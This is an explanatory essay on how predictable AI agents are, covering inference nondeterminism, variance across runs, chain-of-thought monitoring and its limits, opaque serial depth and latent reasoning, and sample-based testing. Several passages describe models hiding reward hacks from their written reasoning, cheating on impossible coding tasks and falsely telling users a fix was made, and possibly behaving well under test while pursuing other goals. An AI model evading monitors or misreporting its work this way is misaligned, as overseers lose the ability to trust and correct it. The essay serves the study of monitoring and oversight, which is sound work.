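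Sometimes people can predict an agent's outcome without being able to predict its actions. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew that it would try to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety whom Yampolskiy quotes, calls this a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". As a chess engine gets stronger, its human opponents find its moves harder to predict, even though everyone can be more confident that it will win. Vinge's Principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is that a less intelligent agent can't accurately predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. The designers of a more intelligent agent must therefore approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do, as Deep Blue's engineers did.

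Outcomes are unusually easy to predict in chess. Engineers chose the engine's goal, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and nothing on the board matters after the game. An AI agent told to raise a company's profits could do so in many ways, and correctly predicting that profits will rise would not help us foresee whether the agent will commit fraud.

Trained systems also have no goal that anyone can look up, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in the forum essay *Pessimism about AI Safety*. If a system's "goal" is a summary of how it tends to behave, they say, using the goal to predict behaviour is circular, because people need to predict the behaviour before they can know the goal. If the goal is something the system learned in training, nobody can be sure what it learned. A robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze may turn out to value red ground, and may start painting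 every floor red once it has paint. Engineers could solve the problem by writing the goal into the system, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no prospect of that for the kind of system that might reach general intelligence. Their charge of circularity seems too strong, because people can infer future behaviour from past behaviour, as they do when they trust a chess engine to win largely because it has won before. But this inference is reliable only to the extent that the new circumstances resemble the old ones, and the robot had no paint in training.

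Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no algorithm can predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent system will act safely:

1. No intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates, because the result depends on weighing reasons and there is no way round the weighing.
2. An algorithm that predicts whether a system is safe has to be simpler than the system.
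3. A sufficiently intelligent system can use any algorithm that is sufficiently simpler than itself, including this one.
4. It could then be certain of the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the first premise. So there is no such algorithm.

They concede that the argument doesn't rule out merely probable predictions, which people often make about themselves. Someone can be fairly sure, without thinking about it, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. But the argument doesn't rule out predictions made with certainty either. Suppose a highly intelligent system controls the drug pump with the ten-unit limit. Before it deliberates, it can be certain that the pump will not exceed the limit, because the limit guarantees this, but it still has to deliberate about the dose.

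Probable predictions need reliable error margins, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can supply them for such systems. They cite a 1970 theorem that, on their reading, requires any good regulator of a system to have the same structure as that system. A machine that could control a superintelligence would then be about as complex as the superintelligence, and we would need to predict its behaviour just as much. This requirement seems too strict for most purposes. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room near 20 degrees by measuring only the temperature, with no information about individual air molecules.

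### How one token changes a run

A copy predicts the original only if both do the same thing with the same input. Language models often don't, most obviously because of the random draw of each token. The probabilities for that draw come from scores, with a score zᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses the example of a model choosing between "eggs" and "butter". Suppose these are the only candidates, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "eggs" about 52 per cent of the time, and at 0.1, about 73 per cent of the time. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest score.

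The random draws are not a deep obstacle to prediction, because they come from a program that calculates random-looking numbers from a starting value, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a model call with the same seed, weights, input, settings and numerical environment gives the same output.

The numerical environment is harder to control. Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 from the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In a forward pass the differences are usually tiny. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that when the two highest scores are almost equal, a difference in the last digit can change which is higher.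 Even a model at temperature zero then picks a different token.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that the order of additions changes from one run to the next mainly because servers process requests from many users together, in batches. To keep the whole graphics chip busy, the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the answer one user gets can depend on that too. A common explanation had been that the chip's many processing units finish in an unpredictable order, but when the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, it got exactly the same result every time.

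The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words that introduce Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Batching doesn't always change a model's output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a smaller model received one prompt alone and in several batches. Its output changed from token 58 onwards in a batch of eight identical prompts, but not in batches of 32 or 128.

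Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix is slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short texts in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a widely used serving system adopted the method within weeks. *LLM-42* instead has the server generate tokens the fast way, recalculate them in a fixed order and return to any point where the two results differ.

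These fixes make a copy behave like the original, but predicting the original still requires running the copy. If the model is an agent, the copy must also get the same results from its searches and commands, which a fixed seed can't guarantee because web pages can change.

A different token can matter more in an agent than in a single answer, where it makes little difference to a reader whether Feynman's birthplace appears as Queens or New York City. The agent may run a different command, and the result becomes part of the input for everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems. Two runs of the same agent on the same problem typically diverged within the first 1 per cent of their text. For one agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the usual temperature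 and token 56 at temperature zero, so removing the random draws delayed the split but did not prevent it.

In one case, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file at an assumed location, put its correction in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and solved the problem. Their first commands already differed, but the change of verb may not have caused the different outcomes, since the runs had many later chances to diverge.

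*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports more reassuring results from 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. The agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order and varied mainly in the details of their commands, which had no significant effect on success. People can therefore predict the order of tools even when they can't predict the exact text. But the two runs that began "Let me search" and "Let me check" also used the same tool and pointed it at different places. Such details may matter more in long tasks, where later steps build on what an early search found.

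### Unpredictable runs with predictable rates

Suppose that at every step an agent has a probability p of a consequential divergence, one that changes what it goes on to do. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one such divergence in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of diverging at each step, it has about a 99.3 per cent chance of diverging during a run of 5,000 steps (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰), and a 50 per cent chance of diverging within about 693. To keep the probability below 1 per cent over 5,000 steps, the chance per step would have to be about two in a million. Real steps are neither independent nor equally risky, and agents sometimes return to their earlier course, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how quickly small chances accumulate.

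The meteorologist Edward Lorenz encountered a similar problem in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation from the rounded value 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. For the same reason, forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Madrid on a particular day three months from now. But they know that July there will be hotter and drier than January, because that depends on sunlight and geography, not on how the weather develops in between.

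An agent's pattern of behaviour over many runs can be stable even when single runs are hard to predict, much as a climate can be stable while the weather varies. The agent's weights, instructions, tools and tasks determine how probable each kind of run is, while random draws and rounding determine which one happens. If an agent fails in 30 per cent of its runs, nobody may be able to say how the next run will end, but in 10,000 independent runs it will fail 3,000 times, give or take 100. The failure rate is stable only while these conditions stay the same, and a new tool can change it.

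Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, measured both kinds of variation. They had seven recent models attempt 100 programming tasks five times each, with marks for partial success. These are their results for the three models with the highest scores:

| Model | Average score (per cent) | Run-to-run margin of the average (points) | Typical variation within a task (points) | Tasks with full marks at least once | Tasks with full marks all five times |
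|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | ±1.9 | 13.6 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | ±1.5 | 7.3 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | ±0.4 | 16.9 | 25 | 1 |

Of the seven models, Claude Fable 5.1 varied most from run to run on a given task but had the steadiest average. That was partly luck, since independent variation of this size would normally give a margin of about 1.5 points, similar to the other six models' margins of 1.2 to 1.9 points. Overall scores were also fairly steady in *EvoWeb* (2026), where coding agents worked through ten successive requests for a web application. Over three repeats, the standard deviation ranged from 0.004 for the steadiest model to about 0.025 for the noisiest, while tiers of models differed by 0.05 or more.

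A steady average can hide large differences between tasks. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4 per cent of the problems on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 15.5 per cent of the problems every time and 47.1 per cent not at all. If it had had a 34.4 per cent chance on every problem, it would have solved fewer than 1 per cent of them all five times. So the outcome varied between runs for only about 37 per cent of the problems, and someone who knew which problems those were could predict the rest quite well.

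Stable rates can still take many runs to measure precisely. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six combinations of agent and model, with 52 runs of each. Results varied more between runs of the same combination than between combinations, and ranking the agents reliably would have taken tens to more than a hundred runs of each. Longer tasks make this worse. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications, where an agent has more decisions to make. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 runs and found that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became longer and more complex.

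### Consistent and inconsistent failures

More capable models fail less often, but according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), improving capability does not automatically improve reliability. The remaining failures are easier to predict if they are consistent, because a failure that happens every time will show up in the first run, while an intermittent one may take many runs to find.

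Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. A model's error-incoherence is 0 if it gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 if its answers scatter but are correct on average. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

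Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this result, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in attempts with more reasoning than the median, although accuracy was about the same.

The effect of model size was mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose slightly with size, though the results were noisy. In the networks that imitated an optimiser, bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues concluded that scale alone is unlikely to make errors consistent, and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit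 of a wrong goal.

Critics objected to the word "incoherence" and to the conclusions drawn from it. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which almost never errs but counts as extremely incoherent. The formula for the programming tasks can also give a high value to an agent that rarely fails. It compares an agent's results on a set of software tests, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, to a perfect row of 1s. For a single test that the agent passes in a share q of its runs, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), so the error-incoherence is q. An agent that fails one time in ten therefore gets 0.9, while one that fails nine times in ten gets 0.1.

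Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that the measure is separate from how often a model errs, and revised the blog post to clarify this. In the same discussion, Hägele and colleagues offered a more accurate name for the measure, "cross-sample error-consistency". RobertM argued that in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved as models grew. The revised summary by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between model size and incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the results better than the paper's emphasis on larger models being more incoherent.

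The finding about length is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The extra variance would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because the longer attempts could still justify more answers.

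The prediction about future accidents has much less support. If a model behaved well during tests and pursued another goal afterwards, an experiment like this one would show only its innocent mistakes, even though its later misbehaviour could be perfectly consistent.

Averaging helps with inconsistent errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. But averaging requires several attempts before any of them takes effect, and an agent usually can't undo the effects of one attempt before making the next.

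## Reasoning that happens inside the model instead of in text

An AI agent usually writes a chain of thought before it acts, so someone who reads this text may learn what the agent is about to do in time to stop it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* that the company first became confident in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. Reading these chains of thought has since become one of the main ways to monitor agents. But a model also does a great deal of computation in its layers between one token and the next, and someone reading the text cannot see it.

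### Why long reasoning needs text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has its own list of numbers, which the layers update one after another. At each layer, an operation called attention lets a token's list draw on the lists for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward along the text, but it can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text itself. The last layer determines the next token, and that token enters the first layer in the next forward pass.

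A model with 100 layers can do only 100 layers' worth of sequential steps for each token. Each layer does a vast number of calculations in parallel, which is enough for many tasks. To add 1,024 numbers, for instance, the model can add them in pairs, add the 512 results in pairs, and reach the total after ten rounds. Other tasks probably can't be divided up this way, such as predicting the state of a cell in the cellular automaton Rule 110. To predict a cell after many thousands of steps, a model would probably have to write down intermediate results and continue from them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* gives planning as a more practical example. Some planning problems also need many sequential steps, if widely believed conjectures are true.

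Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the chain of thought as working memory, where a model stores intermediate results and works on them further. They expect that an AI system capable of the most serious harms, such as secretly copying its own weights to another computer, will need this memory for sophisticated planning. If the plan is long enough, some of it has to appear in the text.

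The reader must also be able to understand the text. Models first learn to predict human writing, which gives them a strong tendency to use words with their ordinary meanings. Later training rewards a chain of thought for leading to correct answers, whether or not people can follow it. The tendency may therefore weaken as developers do more of this later training.

Reading a chain of thought doesn't make a system less computationally opaque, because the model has to do the reasoning before anyone can read it.

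### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell properties of a model's behaviour from its visible reasoning and actions. Guan, Wang and colleagues measured it in *Monitoring Monitorability* using a second model, usually GPT-5 Thinking, as the observer. Their evaluation suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. The result depends on both models, since even a complete explanation in French is useless to an observer that can't process French.

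To score a monitor, researchers need to know what influenced the model, but they can't look this up. Guan and colleagues therefore built three kinds of test in which they could infer it.

Intervention evaluations change one thing in the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In one, the model diagnoses a patient from case notes, with or without the patient's opinion of what is wrong. In another, it judges who was at fault in a real-life quarrel, and some prompts say the user wrote the account. If the answers shift, the change in the prompt must be the cause, and the monitor should find signs of this in the reasoning.

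Process evaluations use problems that have only a few known methods of solution. One physics question asks for the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres in a lifetime of two millionths of a second. Experts listed three methods for solving it, each using particular results from relativity. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find evidence that it did.

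Outcome-property evaluations test whether a monitor can detect behaviour that researchers can establish from the output alone. For example, researchers give the model a programming task with an impossible requirement, such as an unachievable running time. If the program passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating.

The score is the product of two rates:

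g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags a case when the behaviour is present, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it does not flag a case when the behaviour is absent. Their product is 0 for a monitor that flags everything (1 × 0), 0.25 for one that flags cases at random half the time, and 0.98 for one with both rates at 0.99. Accuracy and other common measures depend on how often the behaviour occurs, so they can give misleading comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates.

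Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because a model might have given the same answer without the intervention. Suppose a model guesses among four options, so it picks D 25 per cent of the time. With a hint that D is correct, it follows the hint in 80 per cent of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks D 85 per cent of the time. Researchers see only these two rates, from which they can conclude that the hint caused at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or about 71 per cent of the D answers. A monitor that flags that share gets a perfect score for true positive rate (TPR). But the hint actually caused 94 per cent of the D answers, so the monitor could miss a quarter of these cases and still get a perfect score.

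Guan and colleagues tested models from 2025, including GPT-5 Thinking, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did rather poorly. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did significantly better at every level of reasoning effort, and those that saw everything generally did best. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. A developer can therefore often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be about as capable and much easier to monitor, but it takes more computation to run.

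When harmful actions are rare, even a monitor with a good score can raise many false alarms for every harm it catches. Guan and colleagues did not adjust their monitors for ordinary traffic, where they expect a lower rate of false alarms. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for the metric in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other developers can run these tests on their own models.

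### What the text leaves out

A chain of thought is not a complete record of the computation behind an answer, and a model can misbehave in some ways without writing out any reasoning. Guan and colleagues found the clearest cases in tasks that the model couldn't complete because its tools failed or essential information was missing. It could misbehave just by claiming to have done the task, and some chains of thought gave no sign that it would. In one impossible programming task, the model did write that it could trick the tests but that this was "arguably cheating". In another example, it cheated and told the user that it had made the fix, but its reasoning contained nothing suspicious.

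Apart from the tasks with failed tools or missing information, Guan and colleagues found no clear misses in their outcome-property evaluations, and the few apparent ones seemed to come from wrong labels. This fits the argument that a model has to reason in text to carry out complicated misbehaviour, but not simple misbehaviour. Monitoring is therefore most useful against harms that take planning, and much less useful against a plain lie.

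Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from the safety card of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process took the chain of thought into account. Some of the model's solutions were reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common, while words about hacking became 61 per cent less common. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Monitoring only the reasoning in the first run would have suggested that the model's behaviour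 was improving when it was getting worse.

Other training can make the text more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought C has high mutual information with its output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the chain of thought is known. If the chain of thought gives no information about the output, the two are equal and I is zero. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't rewarded for satisfying one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through earlier training, and monitorability improved in all three. The reward doesn't guarantee that the text gives the real reasons for an output, but a monitor doesn't need them if it can predict the behaviour from the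 text.

### Opaque serial depth

The argument that long reasoning has to pass through text applies only to some model designs. Opaque serial depth measures how far the argument applies to a given model. It is the length of the longest chain of computing steps, each depending on the one before, with nothing human-readable in between.

In a simplified count where each layer is one step, a 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens takes a million steps. A readable token appears after every 100 steps, so the model's opaque serial depth is 100. If the model goes through its layers twice for each token, the depth is 200. Engineers call this reuse of layers recurrent depth, and a model that has it is a looped transformer. A third model might carry an opaque state, a list of numbers that people can't read, from each token to the next through the whole text. Its depth would be 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000.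 Writing ordinary text as well wouldn't reduce the depth, because the reasoning could continue through the state without appearing in the text.

Real layers vary too much to serve as a unit. Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who introduced the measure in March 2026, use circuit depth instead. A circuit breaks a calculation down into simple operations on one or two numbers at a time, and its depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is usually too hard, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

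1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies the activation function, which takes 2 steps.
2. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step, in parallel), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and applies the activation function (1 step), which makes 4.
3. The output neuron multiplies four numbers and adds them, which takes 3 steps.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, they calculated bounds by hand and with a program, at the longest text each model accepts:

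| Model (weights) | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (1 billion) | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B (4 billion) | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B (12 billion) | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B (27 billion) | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program takes a few seconds, while a calculation by hand can take hours, but its bounds are about 28 per cent higher. The length of the text makes little difference, and doubling it adds only 20 steps for the largest model.

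All these figures depend on which points count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, November 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a more definite rule. A point is readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. The point doesn't count if developers added outputs with no human-understandable meaning, or changed the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. Ordinary later training doesn't change whether a point counts as readable, even if the chain of thought becomes garbled. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before training a model, but a low figure doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to follow the model's reasoning.

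Sheffield and colleagues also allow more complicated operations to count as one step, which lowers the figures. For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers in the list for each token and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, lists of 1,152 numbers and room for 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Their detailed calculation gives 1,954, less than half the 4,490 in the table. Depths are therefore comparable only if people calculate them in the same way.

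By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used for each token. If training computation continues to grow fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by about 22 per cent a year and double every three to four years. Latent reasoning, in which a model carries out several steps using internal lists of numbers without writing them as text, could increase depth far more. In a design called COCONUT, the model feeds its final list of numbers back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. A thousand such steps multiply the depth by a thousand. Depth would also increase if agents exchanged opaque states, though not if they exchanged text.

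Opaque serial depth counts steps regardless of what they do. Each of the 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, contains two normalisation procedures that add 100 steps each, for a total of 12,200. Each procedure adjusts only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't contribute any dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition, but a small one compared with the thousandfold increases the measure is meant to detect.

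Extra depth can replace written steps, at least in theory. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) proves that a looped transformer can simulate any computer program with a limit on its time and memory, and that using L loops per token reduces the number of tokens by a factor of L. A calculation that takes 10,000 tokens without loops could take 1,000 with ten loops per token. But this assumes suitable weights, which training may not find. Zhou and Lu conjecture that such reasoning could be hard to learn because training on text gives no direct feedback on unwritten steps.

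### GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was using a new technique that concerned security researchers. The technique was reportedly recurrent depth, and the model was GPT-6 Astra. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) warned that the technique would make models reveal less of their thinking and could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Ryan Greenblatt and other safety researchers were alarmed that Astra seemed to do more of its reasoning outside the visible text. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that Greenblatt and Pachocki were now arguing about a danger they had both warned of as co-authors of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, where they also asked developers to report such changes.

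Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's leading model of 2023. This rules out an opaque state carried through the whole text. In the simplified example, Astra would be at 200 at most, not 1,000,000. But it doesn't rule out a substantial change from the models just before Astra. Sheffield, Greenblatt and colleagues think these models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, because open models have barely become deeper since GPT-4. Astra could therefore be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the usual rate of growth, even doubling the depth would take years.

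OpenAI reported in Astra's system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that its chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Astra could do more without a chain of thought and had more control over what it wrote in one. OpenAI attributed this to the model's greater capability, not to recurrent depth or any direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. Comparing two models that differ only in their loops would help settle the question.

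In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined possible causes with the help of two proxies. The first is how well a model performs without a chain of thought, because a model that can solve a problem silently has less need to write anything. The second is controllability, or how well a model can shape its chain of thought to order. Some architectural changes improved performance without a chain of thought, which makes Greenblatt's concern harder to dismiss. So did lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

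perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens, given the tokens before it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. This is plausible, because writers leave out many of the steps behind their words, and a model that predicts those words has to make up for the missing steps within a forward pass. It is also a problem for monitoring, since lower perplexity is exactly what the first stage of training aims at.

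OpenAI also found that controllability can increase through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and through training on text written by other models. Its earlier results were more reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability was surprisingly low and fell quickly with more training after the first stage. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the leading models of the time. The later study used proxies that OpenAI calls imperfect, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) supports this with the institute's own pre-release tests, which indicate that several properties that make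 models monitorable are weakening.

### Reading latent reasoning

Latent reasoning would be less of a problem if researchers could read the model's internal states. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with DiffusionGemma, a Google model based on Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has 26 billion weights and uses about 4 billion at a time. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, instead of writing one token after another. At each step it passes on the current tokens and, for every position in the block, a list of numbers that people can't read directly.

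If these lists count as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the typical figure is about a third of this maximum. If the lists count as readable, the bound drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The reasoning is the same in both cases, and the bounds differ only by whether people can read what passes between the steps.

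Each list is an average of the number lists that stand for individual tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token at that position. Engels and colleagues restricted this average to the eight most probable tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 3 per cent. Neither restriction reduced the model's performance on tests of mathematics, science and programming, so the model doesn't seem to need information from the excluded tokens. They then examined the tokens they had kept for 800 prompts from real users. Most of the tokens above 3 per cent were guesses at the final text, at the same position or close by. Many of the top eight were harder to interpret, because when the model assigns a high probability to one token, the other seven are fairly arbitrary.

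Engels and colleagues also adapted the evaluations by Guan and colleagues and found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as Gemma 4. Its reasoning may still be harder to follow, because every token in the block can change at every step and later tokens can influence earlier ones. Readable snapshots therefore don't necessarily show how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues found early evidence that it sometimes reasons out of order. They warn that their results depend on the model's design, which ties the number lists closely to tokens, and that other designs or heavy reinforcement learning could make the states much more opaque.

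Looped transformers are convenient for studying reasoning inside the model. Every pass through the loop ends at the same point in the network, so the model's own output stage can turn the state after each pass into a prediction of the next token. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to eight open models with 1 billion to 3.5 billion weights, using prompts that included mathematics problems, harmful requests and questions about short passages.

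In six of the models, 76 to 89 per cent of answer tokens were settled after the first pass, meaning that the model's preferred token never changed again. In a seventh, LoopUS, only 33 per cent were settled after the first pass, but 96 per cent were after the second. Huginn, the largest, was the only model whose tokens settled gradually. It also had 33 per cent settled after the first pass, but took 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90 per cent.

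If the loops served as a hidden chain of thought, harder problems should have kept the models' preferred token changing for longer. But the number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems. Extra passes could also reduce accuracy. Ouro-1.4B, which had learned to use four passes, correctly predicted 60.5 per cent of prompt tokens at its best and 58.0 per cent after six passes.

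These models are far smaller than Astra, and a larger model trained to reason for longer might use its loops differently. The method can also miss reasoning, because it shows only which next token a model favours after each pass. Attention makes the same internal states available when the model works on later tokens, so a state may contain reasoning that affects the answer only several sentences later.

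## Estimating behaviour by testing samples

A developer can estimate how often a model misbehaves without reading its reasoning. In a behavioural test, a person or a program judges each output, and the share of outputs that show the behaviour estimates its rate over the distribution from which the test inputs were drawn. The estimate holds for future use if future inputs come from the same distribution and the model behaves the same way in testing and in use.

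Chance limits how precise an estimate from samples can be. If a model fails in 100 of 10,000 runs, the estimated failure rate is 1 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. For rare failures, the relative standard error is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures seen, so it is about 10 per cent with 100 failures and 50 per cent with four. Testers therefore need many runs to measure the rate of a rare failure, and often they see no failures.

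### The rule of three

A test without failures still puts a limit on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would be only 5 per cent probable:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the rule of three:

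p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that handles a billion queries a day would fail 300,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 runs are too few to show that. To show that the system fails less than once a day on average, testers would need three billion clean runs, equal to three days of its traffic.

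If a system completes n test runs without a failure, this supports only the claim that another n runs would contain at most about three failures on average. A small test can therefore be enough for a large deployment if people can tolerate some failures, as they often can with clumsy wording but seldom with deleted databases.

Safety engineers met the same limit long before large language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software for uses such as aircraft control, where the permitted probability of failure may be one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system with that failure rate fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

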